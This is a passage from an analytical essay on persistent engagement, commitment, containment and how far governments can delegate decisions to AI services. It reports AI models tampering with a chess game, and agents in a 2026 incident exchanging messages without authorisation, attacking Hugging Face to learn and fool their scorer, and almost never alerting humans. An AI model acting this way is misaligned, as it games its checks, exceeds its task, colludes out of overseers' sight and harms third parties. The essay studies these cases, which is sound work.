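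Fischerkeller and Harknett (2021), in *Initiative Persistence as the Central Approach for US Cyber Strategy*, give almost the opposite of Schelling's advice on deterrence. Schelling thought that deterrence often works by leaving the next move to the enemy, who then has to decide whether to start a clash. Fischerkeller and Harknett accept that deterrence seems to have prevented cyberattacks on the scale of armed conflict, but they argue that it has failed below that level. The United States answered intrusions with sanctions, indictments, public accusations and occasional cyber operations, yet the intrusions grew in number and sophistication. Washington also kept its thresholds vague, which encouraged adversaries to probe for them.

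These ideas influenced policy directly. Tanium's *What Many Get Wrong About Persistent Engagement* traces Harknett's role to 2016, when US Cyber Command and the National Security Agency were looking for new approaches. He worked with Fischerkeller and Goldman, a strategist at Cyber Command, on what became the doctrine of persistent engagement, which the command adopted in 2018. Under this doctrine, the command has sent teams to search allied countries' networks for intruders and has disrupted adversaries before they act. Around the 2018 congressional elections, for example, it cut off the internet access of a Russian company that spread political propaganda online.

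### Doubts about persistent engagement

A rival group of scholars, including Erik Gartzke, Jon Lindsay and Joshua Rovner, sees most cyber activity as an intelligence contest. They argue that intruders depend on deception and need secrecy, so they hold back from the most valuable targets, where a serious attack would prompt a thorough investigation. In their view, the contest resembles ordinary spying more than a struggle that could shift the balance of power. Both groups expect constant activity short of war, but they disagree about how much a state can gain from it.

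Jason Healey, a cyber policy researcher at Columbia University, warned in 2019 that persistent engagement could provoke adversaries as easily as it could calm them. The effect is hard to measure because each side keeps most of its operations secret and can describe its own as responses to the other's.

The theory is also hard to refute. Fischerkeller and Harknett reject the excuse that deterrence failed only because the United States wasn't trying hard enough. Yet when American losses continued after 2018, they took this to mean that the country needed to apply persistence more widely. They may be right, since one military command can't secure a whole economy, but a supporter of deterrence could defend deterrence the same way. Their 2020 paper was also part of a project for Cyber Command to support and develop the doctrine, so it isn't an independent assessment.

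Later events support the theory's description of cyberspace more than they support the doctrine. In 2020 Russian intelligence entered the networks of several US government departments through a software update, and a private security company discovered the intrusion. In February 2024 American agencies reported that Chinese state hackers had kept access to some critical infrastructure networks for at least five years. These intrusions fit the constant contact that the theory describes, but the second also means that the United States had failed to find or remove the Chinese hackers for most of the time it had practiced persistent engagement. Nobody outside the government can say how many other intrusions the doctrine prevented.

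Even if the theory is right, "continuous" need not mean that one system never stops working. Suppose that a new flaw appears at a random time, that an attacker needs $a$ days to find it, and that a defender inspects the network every $T$ days and always finds the flaw. If $T$ is no longer than $a$, the defender always gets there first. Otherwise the attacker wins the race with probability

$$1 - \frac{a}{T}.$$

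If an attacker needs 6 days, a defender who inspects monthly loses 80% of the time, while one who inspects every 6 days never loses. A schedule of short tasks can therefore replace continuous attention, as long as the gap between tasks is no longer than the time the attacker needs.

If the attacker improves and $a$ falls to 2 days, inspecting every 6 days loses two thirds of the time, even though the service still completes every task it receives. A second service could monitor how quickly attackers find flaws and recommend more frequent inspections. Someone would also have to notice if the attackers stopped looking for flaws and began bribing employees.

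Fischerkeller and Harknett propose to build persistence into institutions (government departments, private companies and alliances) and to involve ordinary citizens. None of these has to be a single system with a single goal.

### Commitments need someone who will still be there

A promise or threat affects an opponent only if the opponent expects someone to carry it out. Schelling's best example is the American garrison in West Berlin, whose 7,000 soldiers couldn't have stopped the Soviet army. According to Schelling, their purpose was to die in a way that would make it impossible for the United States to give up the city quietly. Individual soldiers came and went, but the garrison and the government whose reputation depended on it remained.

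Schelling also argued that commitments depend on each other, so that if the United States gave way in Berlin, Soviet leaders would stop believing its promises elsewhere. Commitments can be linked in this way only if others can recognise the party making them as the same one from one crisis to the next. An AI service that runs for an afternoon doesn't meet this condition, because nobody can reward or punish it next year. But other governments expect a state to keep an agreement even if the ambassador who signed it retires soon afterwards. A service could likewise draft an offer, provided that a government committed to honouring it.

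Memory matters here because a breach has no lasting cost if the other side forgets it. In the earlier example of a tacit limit, a breach gained 6 at once and cost 2 in each later round, and the limit held with a weight of 0.8 on the next round. Now suppose that in each round there is a one in ten chance that the other side loses its record of the breach and lets the limit resume. The weight becomes $0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.72$, and the loss is

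$$\frac{0.72 \times 2}{1 - 0.72} \approx 5.1.$$

That is less than 6, so the limit fails. Better record-keeping would restore it without any change in what either side wants.

Some governments have tried to make commitments that would hold even if their leaders stopped wanting to keep them. Schelling mentions a Swiss order of April 1940, which every soldier carried in his service book. It declared that Switzerland would fight if attacked, and that soldiers should treat any message to the contrary as enemy propaganda. A Norwegian directive of 1949 told officers to mobilise after an armed attack whether or not the government gave the order. Schelling thought such orders could help deter an attacker but could also be quite dangerous. A Swiss army that obeyed the 1940 order might have ignored a real ceasefire.

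A self-renewing goal could make a party less reliable about keeping promises. A system free to use any means to make a country safer has a reason to drop a promise as soon as keeping it no longer seems to help. Schelling described commitment as giving up options that a government might otherwise find too attractive. A system with an open-ended goal might still keep its word to protect its reputation, but others would have to trust it to decide every time that its reputation was worth protecting.

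### Containment under nine presidents

American containment of the Soviet Union shows how a policy can last without one person directing it throughout. It began under Harry Truman and continued in some form through nine presidencies. George Kennan, an American diplomat in Moscow, laid out the reasoning in 1946 and 1947. He thought the United States should patiently resist Soviet expansion until the Soviet system mellowed or broke up.

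Successive administrations kept this aim but repeatedly changed the means. Truman's advisers proposed a large military build-up in 1950, and Congress agreed to pay for it because of the Korean War. Dwight Eisenhower ran for president in 1952 on a platform that called containment "negative, futile and immoral". Once in office he kept the policy and tried to make it cheaper by relying more on nuclear threats. In the summer of 1953 he had three teams each spend several weeks making the case for a rival strategy. Kennan led one of the teams, even though Eisenhower's secretary of state had eased him out of the diplomatic service.

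That secretary, John Foster Dulles, also revised his views in office. Schelling compares two of his articles, from 1954 and 1957. In the first, Dulles wanted the United States to keep to itself when, where and how it would respond to aggression. In the second, he wanted forces in Europe that could hold off a conventional attack, so that the Soviet Union would have to decide whether to start a nuclear war. Later presidents strengthened conventional forces, negotiated arms limits and opened relations with China. Ronald Reagan built up the armed forces again, then signed a treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev to abolish a whole class of missiles.

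Nobody carried out a single plan from beginning to end. Kennan lived to see the Soviet Union collapse, but by 1950 he already thought Washington was making his idea of containment too military. In 1966 he testified to the Senate against U.S. policy in Vietnam. Containment continued from one administration to the next through treaties, files, garrisons and trained staff. Congress mostly voted the money a year at a time, so even the forces in Germany depended on repeated short-term decisions.

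Institutions can also persist in a mistake. The chain of commitments that protected Berlin helped keep the United States fighting in Vietnam. In March 1965 John McNaughton, a senior Pentagon official, estimated that 70% of the American aim there was to avoid a humiliating defeat that would damage the United States' reputation as a guarantor, and 10% was to give the people of South Vietnam a better life. A commitment that began as a means to containment had become most of the reason for continuing. This happened without any individual or machine having an open-ended goal of fighting in Vietnam.

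### Where the comparison with AI services fails

Containment is evidence that memory, standing tasks, commitments and plans can outlast the people who work on them. The officials who renewed it also had goals of their own. Many wanted to resist the Soviet Union before anyone told them to, and kept wanting it when they changed posts, so they still had some idea of what to work on when they had no further instructions. Containment therefore doesn't show that a ministry could hand all this work to AI services, each with a limited job.

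An office staffed by AI services would have the files and the schedule but not these people. If nobody renewed its tasks thoughtfully, it might stop, or keep producing reports on a threat that had changed. The human officials in charge would have to renew the tasks, and they would need to understand the work well enough to see when it was no longer useful. That understanding could become difficult to maintain if the services did nearly all the work.

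The officials also disagreed. Eisenhower's teams had different strategies to defend, and each new administration had a political reason to look for faults in the last one. Several services built on one model, by contrast, might all miss the same faults. An official who thought the policy was wrong could also resign or speak to Congress, as Kennan did. A service that stays within its task is usually safer, but it doesn't provide this kind of dissent.

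The United States also had time to change course on containment. Eisenhower could spend a summer comparing strategies, whereas the defender of a network may have a few hours. A government could prepare by writing limited instructions in advance and setting a point at which the service must stop and ask. But such instructions can be badly suited to the situation by the time someone uses them, as the Swiss order of 1940 shows.

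### Breaking the rules for the sake of a bounded task

Evidence suggests that a system can step outside the rules without having open-ended goals, so the converse of premise 4 appears to be false. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) reports that in 2025 Palisade Research gave reasoning models the very limited task of winning one game of chess, and the models sometimes tampered with the game.

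This behaviour is usually called specification gaming, which means satisfying the literal measure of success in a way its designer didn't intend. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports it in leading models from all the frontier AI companies. Reinforcement learning for reasoning made it substantially more common, and so did letting a model spend more effort on a problem. Standard precautions reduced it but didn't eliminate it. In most of the test settings, at least one model rarely cheated, so those tasks didn't force models to cheat.

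A model might have produced these results because it learned particular tricks that earned rewards in training, or because it learned a general habit of trying anything that could work. The researchers could not tell which, because they had no access to the companies' training data. Neither explanation requires a goal that lasts beyond the task. In Qiao and Wang's terms, a model can combine a limited objective with unlimited measures.

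Tampering with a chess game is still a different skill from the one premise 4 describes. The model changes only the means and keeps "win" as its objective, whereas Kennedy and Khrushchev had to reconsider what they would accept as success. A system could be very good at getting around rules without ever reassessing its original objective.

### What the Hugging Face agents wanted

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents, each of which was supposed to work alone on a cybersecurity test, began exchanging messages without authorisation. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI invited three outside investigators, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, to study the agents' reasoning. Two of them work for METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. Their report is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*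 (2026).

The agents' tasks were bounded, and many had received tasks that turned out to be impossible. They already had a way to produce correct answers, but wrongly believed that the automatic scorer would check how they had obtained them. So they wanted to learn how the scorer worked and how to deceive it. The investigators looked at the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons:

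| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
| --- | --- |
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared tools or access | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping the other agents | 21 |

About 60% of these agents seem to have acted mainly to understand the scorer. The counts are approximate because AI models did the sorting and the investigators had little time to check it.

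Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their assignment. At least one called it malicious and refused to take part, but hesitation rarely changed what agents did. A search of about 1,300 transcripts found only a handful of agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried to.

Most of the activity came from a model that OpenAI calls its "highly-persistent internal model". The name does not show that the model had a persistent goal, because an agent can keep working on a task until it ends and then have no objective left.

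The group, however, developed most of what persistence requires. Its messages and files served as a memory. Some agents assigned work to others, or promised to leave shared resources alone until another agent had finished. Agents near the end of their runs passed on what they had learned, and a later wave of agents adopted some of the earlier wave's practices. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Ajeya Cotra, writing in a personal capacity, describes projects that lasted through several agents' "lifetimes". No one at OpenAI had assigned these projects. This seriously challenges the idea that bounded tasks are enough to prevent lasting, unauthorised aims, because agents with separate tasks and a shared obstacle created a common project that none of them had to sustain alone.

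It is less clear what each agent wanted. *Are we existentially threatened by the type of AI*, posted on the forum LessWrong before the investigators published their findings, proposed that the agents were "score-seeking", meaning that they tried to get a high score from whatever was grading their current actions and had no long-term plan to gain power. This fits the agents' interest in the scorer well, but it fits less well with agents that helped others after concluding that they would gain nothing. The post had allowed, however, that training agents to cooperate might lead them to collude.

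Some agents risked failing their own tasks to obtain information for the group. A few described this as altruism, but one of them reasoned that "our own utility maybe already near zero", so it may have thought it had little to lose. Pressure from other agents also played a part.

*The Hugging Face Incident*, another early commentary, suggests that training can produce goals at several levels at once. An agent might want to succeed at the present task, to repeat the kinds of action that worked before, and to gain generally useful abilities. The third would be closer to an open-ended goal. An agent that collected access "in case" might have been pursuing it, or might only have hoped to find something that would help with its score.

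The investigation could not settle this. It did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The investigators also could not ask the main model new questions, so they could not test whether a fresh copy with a solvable task and no messages from the other agents would have pursued any of the same goals.

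## Who redefines the problem when the rules change

The agents that attacked Hugging Face changed their task without asking anyone. When an opponent changes the rules of a conflict, someone has to change the task deliberately, and a government that relies on AI services has to decide whether an official or a machine should do it. Drexler expected officials to keep the job, even if AI systems became far better at analysis.

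### Drexler's case for human choice

His argument has five steps:

1. If an AI system makes better decisions than people, counting both speed and quality, competition pushes people to let it act directly. This applies to tactical work such as guiding missiles, where there is no time to ask.
2. Strategic plans unfold over months or years. The stakes are higher, and people may disagree about what makes a plan good, so quality matters more than speed.
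3. A system that can make an excellent decision can also suggest an excellent set of options. Leaders can therefore use its analysis without giving it control.
4. A strategy that people approve slowly can include a fast response. American officials revised their nuclear strategy over decades, and it provides for an immediate counterstrike.
5. Handing over higher and higher decisions therefore brings growing risks and shrinking benefits, so leaders will choose to keep their authority.

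Drexler called the arguments that competition would force governments to cede strategic control "surprisingly weak".

Step 4 covers only events that planners foresaw clearly enough to write an instruction for. For the rest, Drexler assumes that profoundly surprising events requiring a superhumanly fast, large-scale rethinking of strategy will be rare, especially if leaders have already been using excellent AI advice. If one did happen, a leader could still scan a menu of good options and choose quickly.

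This premise is harder to defend when the rules are contestable. An opponent who knows that approval takes 20 minutes has a reason to look for a move that takes ten, whereas a slow government response doesn't make earthquakes more common.

History still partly supports the premise, because the surprises in most wars called for a fast tactical response and a slower strategic one. German tanks needed days to reach the Meuse, and Britain had months to reorganise its shipping in 1917. Van Riper's attack on the Blue fleet was over within minutes, but Blue needed better missile defence in those minutes, and it had time to reconsider its ultimatum before the attack.

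Nuclear warning is the hardest case for Drexler, since a leader may have only minutes to decide. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that it was a false alarm, partly because he expected a real first strike to involve far more than five. He was right, as the satellites had detected sunlight reflected from clouds. A system programmed to retaliate as soon as the satellites reported a launch would have started a war.

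Drexler also proposed a way to make surprises rarer. Teams of AI systems would compete to design attacks and defences in physical simulations that deliberately favoured the attackers, and governments would then build the defences that held up with a wide margin. The simulations could reveal many new weapons and tactics in advance, but they would be less likely to reveal that a rival planned to call its blockade a quarantine.

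Looking back at his report in 2023, Drexler conceded that language models had made general-purpose agents easier to build than he had expected. He thought people would probably build them, but still saw no persuasive reason to prefer them to organised groups of task-focused systems. His later essay *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, which mentions a model released in late 2025, describes how such a group would work. Several models propose competing plans and criticise each other's. People choose between the plans, with help from AI systems that point out problems. Specialised systems then carry out bounded tasks with fixed budgets and authority, and people use the results to revise "both means and ends".

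Under premise 3, a party to a serious conflict must revise its ends, and in this arrangement no AI system needs a lasting goal to do so. The essay argues that systems in opposing roles will rarely collude if their training differs and designers restrict their communication. The attack on Hugging Face shows how agents can cooperate when neither condition holds. The essay doesn't return to the premise about rare surprises.

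### What the US military has measured

Step 3 requires AI systems to suggest good options quickly, and the US Air Force tested this in 2025 in three experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). Human teams and AI tools each drew up courses of action, sequences of military steps that carry out a commander's intent. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) gives the figures for the second experiment, and Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an official account, gives those for the third.

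| | DASH-2 | DASH-3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The problem | Attack given targets with given aircraft and weapons | A mix of air, sea, space and cyber problems |
| Human teams | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | About 19 minutes, with 48% of plans viable |
| AI tools | 10 plans in about 8 seconds | Under a minute, with 97% of the best tool's plans viable |

Major General Robert Claude told reporters that not all of the AI plans in DASH-2 would have worked. The errors were subtle, such as choosing a sensor unsuited to the weather, and he expected that people would need to check the plans for the foreseeable future. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* reports that the tools were about as accurate as people, and that one change to one algorithm would have raised its share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. Both accounts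 can be true if many of the human plans also had faults.

The 97% in DASH-3 compares the best of several tools with ordinary human performance. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026) describes the tool's other advantages. Most of the human participants had trained for air operations, and the organisers deliberately gave them unfamiliar problems under stress. Both sides received about 20 pages of briefing documents. The winning company had reformatted every spreadsheet and translated the narrative text for its software, while the people often forgot or misremembered what they had read. A well-prepared tool therefore beat poorly prepared people at one of the 13 steps the Air Force counts in making a plan. None of the industry tools was ready for operational use.

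People had also defined the problem before timing began. The briefing stated the commander's intent and listed the available weapons with their chances of success. One task was to protect a disabled, drifting navy ship. A tool could score well by planning the protection without assessing whether the ship might be bait.

The Army's evidence is about labour. Pfaff watched four years of experiments with AI-assisted targeting at the XVIII Airborne Corps. In *Fighting with Data* (2026), he cites a finding that 20 people there could do fire support work (matching weapons to targets) that had taken many more in the Iraq War. The software took over much of the work of sorting and correlating data, and people spent more time deciding what the data meant and how much risk to accept. The staffing figure does not show whether their decisions were any better.

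People can approve an AI's plan without really checking it. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, describe a wargame at the US Army War College in July 2025 in which one team used Donovan, a system running GPT-4o. The team adopted a plan from Donovan that ignored limits on resources. When the players noticed the flaw half an hour later, one of them still objected, "The machine said it was okay." The team nearly lost the game because of the delay. Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal, and GPT-4o was already an old model by then.

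A better model may not reduce the number of faulty plans that get past review, because the reviewer may come to trust it and check less carefully. If 30% of a model's plans are faulty and a careful reviewer catches 80% of those, 6% of all plans are faulty and get through. If a better model produces only 10% faulty plans, but a more trusting reviewer catches just 30% of them, 7% get through.

### The race to hand over decisions

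The strongest reason to remove the reviewer altogether is that a rival might do so first. In a simple model, two governments each choose between keeping human approval and letting an AI system respond by itself. If only one automates, it gains a speed advantage worth $a$ and its rival loses the same amount. Each automated system also adds an expected loss of $c$ for both governments, because it may start a war by mistake. The table gives the result for the government that chooses the row.

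| | Rival keeps approval | Rival automates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keep approval | $0$ | $-a-c$ |
| Automate | $a-c$ | $-2c$ |

Automating is better by $a-c$ whatever the rival does. If $a = 3$ and $c = 2$, both governments automate and end up at −4, though both could have had 0. If $a = 1$ and $c$ is still 2, neither should automate. Drexler in effect argues that $a$ is large in tactical decisions and small in strategic ones, because leaders who choose quickly from an AI system's options lose little time.

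Even where $a$ exceeds $c$, the governments could observe a tacit limit on automation. With $a = 3$ and $c = 2$, a government that breaks the limit gains 1 at once and loses 4 in each later round, so by the earlier condition the limit holds if both sides give the next round a weight of at least 0.2. But each side must be able to see a breach, and from outside, software that waits for a person's approval looks much like software that doesn't. Governments also can't measure $a$ reliably in peacetime, and the companies that sell automated systems benefit from a high estimate.

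In an invented timeline, small unmanned boats leave two merchant ships at minute 0 and head for a naval base, where nobody has planned for such an attack. They will arrive at minute 12. The timeline uses planning times of 19 minutes and one minute, both from DASH-3, and assumes one minute to detect the boats, five for a commander to choose, and two to carry out an order.

| Minute | People plan and choose | AI plans, a commander chooses | AI plans and acts |
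| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Sensors report the boats | Sensors report the boats | Sensors report the boats |
| 2 | Staff are planning | The commander receives a list of options | The system orders guns to stop the boats and missiles to hit the port that the ships came from |
| 4 | Staff are planning | The commander is reading | The guns stop the boats, and the missiles are on their way |
| 7 | Staff are planning | The commander orders the guns to fire and rejects the missile strike | The missiles have hit the port |
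| 9 | Staff are planning | The guns stop the boats | |
| 12 | The boats hit the base | | |
| 20 | The first plan is ready | | |
| 60 | Investigators learn that a third country had hired the ships | The same news arrives | The same news arrives, after a strike on the wrong country |

Automating the planning saves 18 minutes, and automating the choice saves another five. Human approval is fast enough if the boats need at least nine minutes to arrive. If they need between four and nine minutes, only the fully automated system stops them, and an opponent who knew these times would try to attack from that far away.

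Drexler can answer that the commander should authorise the guns in advance but keep the decision about missiles. That would stop the boats at minute 4 without a strike on the wrong country. Waiting to retaliate would be harmful only if the first attack could destroy the missiles or cut off the commander. Nuclear powers addressed that danger partly by putting missiles on submarines, which an enemy can't easily find. A government can therefore keep the decision and reduce $a$ by paying for the ability to wait.

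### How much authority to give in advance

An order to fire on any unidentified boat within two kilometres of the base is a narrow instruction, while an order to do whatever is necessary to protect the base is delegation, even if a minister signed it. Drexler wrote that approved strategies could "allow for great flexibility under extraordinary circumstances", which could cover either order. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether the signer could have said beforehand what the system would not do. Limits on targets and an expiry date make that question easier to answer.

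Narrow orders are also vulnerable because an opponent can study them. It could fill the boats with refugees, so that guns following a reasonable order would kill civilians in front of the world's media. The computer scientist David Parnas raised a related problem in the 1980s, when he resigned from a panel advising the Reagan administration's missile defence programme. As the political scientist Jon Lindsay recounts in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, Parnas argued that nobody could write fire-control software without making assumptions about enemy weapons, and that the enemy could change those weapons on the day of battle. Programmers normally repair military software in the field, and in Vietnam they left debugging notes on the walls of the trucks that carried the computers. A missile war lasting 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for such repairs.

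Parnas was writing about older software, and a current model could probably rewrite a faulty program within minutes. But it would still have to recognise that the program was faulty and decide what the program should do about refugees.

### What the menu leaves out

Leaders who choose from an AI system's options can't choose one that it leaves out. They may also receive more options than they can review. Two companies' tools in DASH-2 each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. A commander who spent ten seconds on each solution would need 50 minutes for one problem. Software has to shorten the list, and whoever sets the software's criteria makes part of the decision.

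Drexler suggests comparing options by Pareto criteria, which drop an option only if another is at least as good in every respect and better in one. Suppose plan A costs 3 with a risk of 2, plan B costs 4 with a risk of 1, and plan C costs 5 with a risk of 2. The software drops C because A is cheaper and no riskier. If C was the only plan a neutral neighbour would tolerate, but nobody had listed the neighbour's reaction as a criterion, the commander never learns that C was an option.

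This is a serious problem for human choice but a poor argument for delegation, because a system acting alone would choose from the same options it would have suggested, using the same criteria. A better remedy is to have another system, preferably from a different developer, look for missing options and criteria, as the competing planners and critics in Drexler's essay would. It also helps if the commander can reject the whole list and has time to ask for another.

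### Whether machines can form a new explanation

Some critics think AI systems can't help here even as advisers, because they lack the kind of reasoning that produces a new account of a situation. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce called this abduction. *Probabilistic Abduction* uses a bag of beans to explain how it differs from deduction and induction:

- In deduction, all the beans in the bag are white and these beans came from the bag, so these beans are white.
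- In induction, these beans came from the bag and they are white, so all the beans in the bag are white.
- In abduction, all the beans in the bag are white and these beans are white, so these beans came from the bag.

An abductive conclusion may be false, since the beans could have come from somewhere else. Commanders still need abduction because they have to guess what an enemy is doing from the little they can see. Petrov used it when he attributed reports of five missiles to a fault in the system.

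Hunter and Bowen (2023), in *We'll Never Have a Model of an AI Major-General*, argue that war requires abductive reasoning, while machine learning relies on induction. They conclude that AI will be of limited use in tactical and strategic command, and that neither more data nor more computing power can fix this. They started from a book by Erik Larson. TechTalks' *Abductive inference* explains his view that machine-learning algorithms are engines of induction.

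The argument doesn't justify the step from how a system learns to what it can do afterwards. A language model learns from examples, which is induction, but it can then write a valid proof, which is deduction. If inductive training doesn't rule out deduction, it's unclear why it should rule out abduction.

Simple abduction is also easy to compute. Suppose that one bag holds only white beans, that a fifth of the beans in another are white, and that somebody chose a bag at random and drew three white beans. (The second bag is large enough for its proportions to stay the same.) The probability that they came from the first bag is

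$$\frac{1}{1 + 0.2^3} \approx 0.99.$$

A defender of Hunter and Bowen could reply that the program chose between two explanations a person had supplied, and would not have suspected that an opponent had painted the beans. Abduction in this stronger sense means adding a possibility that was not on the list, as an unaware player must.

On this reading, Hunter and Bowen's claim was reasonable in 2023. The agent that balanced a pole on a cart, for example, could explain a surprise only by changing quantities already in its model. The systems that now lead on ARC-AGI-3 write down rules for games that nobody has explained to them and revise those rules when their predictions fail. That looks like forming a new explanation, and it came from the kind of progress Hunter and Bowen said could not produce one. The games may have been built from ideas in the models' training data, but human commanders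 also mostly recombine familiar ideas. Nobody has yet shown that a model is better than an experienced staff at explaining the behaviour of an opponent who is trying to mislead them.

Wilcox and Metcalf repeat the claim that machines can't perform abduction and offer a test of it. In an exercise on 1 July 2025, Army students drafted American responses to a Chinese cyberattack. Neither the students nor the machine, Donovan, mentioned Taiwan. Wilcox and Metcalf treat Donovan's omission as a failure of abduction, but since the students also left Taiwan out, the exercise doesn't distinguish people from machines. The lead facilitator noticed the omission, apparently because he could compare these students with earlier ones he remembered, who had written when Taiwan was more often in the news.

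Pfaff disagrees and considers AI systems particularly valuable in supporting abduction. In his hypothetical example, software detects that a group of armoured vehicles is too spread out for defence and too irregular for attack. Soldiers suggest that it may be a feint, or that the vehicles may be protecting something valuable such as air defences. The software then searches for signals and movements that would support either idea. Hunter and Bowen could accept this example, because people think of the explanations while the software finds the anomaly and tests them. But Pfaff expects some systems to propose explanations as well. The US government was already funding research on this in 2018. Datanami's *U.S. Pursues ‘Abductive’ Reasoning to Divine Intent* (2018) described a programme to generate "explicit alternative interpretations of events" from conflicting and possibly deceptive sources.

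### Prediction, judgment and institutions

The economist Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay argued in *Prediction and Judgment* (2022) that a machine that explained events perfectly would still leave open what to do about them. They define prediction as using available information to fill in what is missing, which includes recognising a tank in a photograph. Judgment is deciding which outcomes matter and by how much.

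Lindsay's later article illustrates the difference with an umbrella. Two people see the same forecast of a 30% chance of rain. The first minds getting wet five times as much as carrying an umbrella and should take one, because $0.3 \times 5 = 1.5$ is more than 1. The second minds getting wet only twice as much and should leave it at home, because $0.3 \times 2 = 0.6$ is less than 1.

Goldfarb and Lindsay conclude that easier prediction makes good data and clear judgment more valuable, so armed forces with more AI will depend more on people. They also expect opponents to attack the data and the judgment. DASH-3 fits their first conclusion well, since the best tool succeeded after its developers had cleaned the data and officers had stated what they wanted.

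In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, Lindsay asks why businesses find these conditions easier to meet than armies do. A ride-hailing company can automate routes and bills because it has standard maps and records of many earlier trips, and because contracts and laws make other people's behaviour fairly predictable. Lindsay goes through eight conditions that favour machine learning, from the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell. They include clear goals, plenty of past examples, and a task that changes slowly. He finds that war complicates all eight, though armies can often meet one, tolerance for error.

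Lindsay thinks military AI works where an organisation has a settled way of handling a stable problem, and he notes that geography, shared infrastructure and mutual restraint make some conflicts more stable than others. If he is right, a tacit limit helps the AI systems on both sides by keeping the conflict similar to their earlier data. The systems would be least reliable just after somebody breaks the limit, when leaders most want advice.

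Lindsay described all the AI then attracting attention as automated prediction, but current agents also make plans and carry them out. His view that judgment remains a human task is harder to defend if it means that a machine can't weigh one outcome against another. In the nuclear board game described earlier, a model declined to launch and gave the other nation's civilians as a reason. Lindsay's view is easier to defend as a claim about who has the authority to decide. A model can state a preference about how many casualties a port is worth, but citizens have not chosen it to make that decision and can't remove it from office.

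Pfaff makes a similar distinction, taken from the economists John Kay and Mervyn King, between puzzles and mysteries. A puzzle has a right answer, and more data can help find it, as when software identifies a vehicle. A mystery, such as what an enemy intends, may never have an answer that anyone can confirm. Pfaff adds that a failed plan may still have been the best one available, so commanders can't simply trust whichever system has the best record of results.

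### A role for people is not a role for persistent machine goals

People often claim both that humans must define the problem and that open-world conflict is beyond bounded AI systems. The first claim doesn't support premise 4, which is about lasting goals in the machine. If Hunter and Bowen are right about abduction, a machine with a lasting goal would lack it too, because pursuing a goal for longer doesn't supply a missing kind of reasoning. If they are wrong, a service can propose a new explanation within an afternoon's task, and an official can decide whether to act on it.

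By Goldfarb and Lindsay's argument, a machine with its own goals seems less suitable because its judgments might differ from those of the government it works for. A government that wants decisions to follow its own preferences has to state them and correct them as events change.

The delegation race comes closer to supporting premise 4, because it gives governments a reason to remove people from the decision. But the race rewards speed, and a fast system doesn't need a lasting goal. For example, the guns at the naval base could operate under an order that expires the next morning.

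A lasting goal would be most useful where a system had to act for a long time without new instructions. Britain has prepared for a situation like this. Each prime minister handwrites letters to the commanders of the country's missile submarines, to be opened only if an attack has destroyed the government. The letters are secret, but the options reportedly include retaliating, not retaliating, joining an ally's forces, and using the commander's own judgment. An order to retaliate or hold back is a bounded task. A commander told to use their own judgment has to decide what the war is now about, and a human would bring to that decision loyalties that could not all be listed in a letter. An AI system given the same instruction would need an aim that still applied after the government it served was gone. A prime minister who did not trust a machine with such an aim could still give it one of the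 narrower orders.
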